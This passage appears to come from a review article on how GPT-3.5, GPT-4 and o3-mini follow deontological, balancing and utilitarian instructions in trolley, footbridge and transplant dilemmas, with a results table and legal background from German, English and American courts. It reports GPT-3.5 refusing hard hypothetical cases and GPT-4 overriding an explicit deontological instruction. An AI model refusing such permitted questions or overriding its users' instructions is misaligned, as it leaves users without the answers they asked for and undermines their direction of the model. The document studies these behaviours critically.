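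The refusals also affect the study's main test. Engel and colleagues predicted that models would intervene least under the deontological instruction, more under the balancing one and most under the utilitarian one. The average across the three models followed this order, but o3-mini was the only model that did so individually. GPT-4 intervened slightly more often when told to balance than when told to save as many lives as possible. GPT-3.5 intervened least when told to balance, though it follows the predicted order if its refusals are left out.

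The switch, footbridge and transplant cases show more clearly how GPT-4 and o3-mini responded to the instructions. o3-mini's values in the footbridge case are again calculated from averages.

| Model and case | Deontological | Balancing | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, switch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4, footbridge | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-4, transplant | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| o3-mini, switch | 0% | 96% | 100% |
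| o3-mini, footbridge | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| o3-mini, transplant | 0% | 24% | 100% |

GPT-4 may have followed only half of the deontological instruction, the ban on using people as a means. A model that applied only that ban would answer the switch and footbridge cases as GPT-4 did. It would still violate the instruction to disregard numbers, because saving more people is the only reason to divert the trolley.

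The transplant case is a problem for this interpretation, because the surgeon plainly uses a healthy person as a means and GPT-4 approved every time. The prompt's wording could explain this. Some of the dilemmas had no lever, so Engel and colleagues fitted them to the same format by adding a final condition, such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients." If the transplant prompt ended this way, its last sentence mentioned saving five people but not killing one, and a model that chooses whichever option is described with the word "save" would act every time.

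o3-mini obeyed both halves of the deontological instruction. Engel and colleagues consider this encouraging, but criticise the model for ignoring the instruction to balance, since it intervened almost as often with that instruction (73 percent) as with none (76 percent). The criticism seems too harsh. The instruction says that dignity and the number of lives both matter without saying how much, and a model that already weighed both would have no reason to change. With the balancing instruction, o3-mini usually declined to kill the healthy person for her organs and almost always diverted the trolley, which many people would regard as a reasonable balance.

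Following a principle can also make a model's choices less like people's. Engel and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers were closest to people's under the deontological instruction, which it mostly did not follow. o3-mini did follow that instruction, which made its answers less like people's than they were with no instruction, because people intervene in many of these cases.

With no instruction, the three models together intervened in 64 percent of replies, compared with 52 percent for people. Engel and colleagues infer that the models are more utilitarian. But intervening isn't always the utilitarian choice in the Absurd Trolley Problems, where it can mean killing a cat to save five lobsters. The difference may therefore partly reflect a bias towards pulling the lever.

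Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether three small open models apply a principle consistently. For each of four scenarios, they wrote three questions worded to suggest deontology, three to suggest utilitarianism and three to suggest virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. They then looked for logical conflicts between the answers. The highest conflict rate, 78 percent, came from deontological questions about lying to a mother with dementia.

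In the only scenario that gives numbers of lives, a hospital director can fund either care for 10 dying children or a clinic that would save 50 adults a year. The deontological and utilitarian questions each produced conflicts in two of nine pairs of answers (22 percent). Because the numbers of lives never changed, these conflicts can't show how the models respond to them.

The results are weak evidence even of inconsistency. In the dementia scenario, one question is whether lying is right given the duty to tell the truth, and another is whether telling the truth is right given the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The questions concern different acts and stress different duties, so a model's answers could differ without being inconsistent.

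### What courts say about weighing lives

Engel and colleagues modelled their deontological instruction on German constitutional law. Germany's Aviation Safety Act once allowed the government to shoot down a hijacked aircraft about to be used as a weapon against people in a building, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck this provision down. According to Engel and colleagues, it is settled law that human dignity categorically forbids the government from balancing lives against each other. The rule binds the state, so it doesn't by itself determine what a passer-by at a switch may do.

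English and American courts have been less uniform. An English court held in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884) that saving other lives does not justify killing one person. Engel and colleagues contrast this with *United States v. Holmes* (1842), in which an American court accepted that overwhelming danger could justify killing an innocent person if the killer would otherwise die. They add that the common law considers a person's role, so a surgeon has duties that a witness who brings a patient to hospital doesn't.

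A model can therefore save the larger group, as most people would, and still give advice that breaks the law of the country where someone uses it. Engel and colleagues point out that users had no warning of this. A lawyer who read the public documentation of the models they tested would not have learned that GPT-3.5 would refuse hard cases or that GPT-4 would override a deontological instruction.

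o3-mini's answers look compatible with the German rule, but a categorical rule requires more than declining to act at five against one. It requires the same answer however many people are at risk, and the researchers never changed the number within a case. An instruction could make a model more reluctant to act without making it stop counting, and a test with more and more people on the track, like the one suggested for the footbridge case, would reveal the difference.
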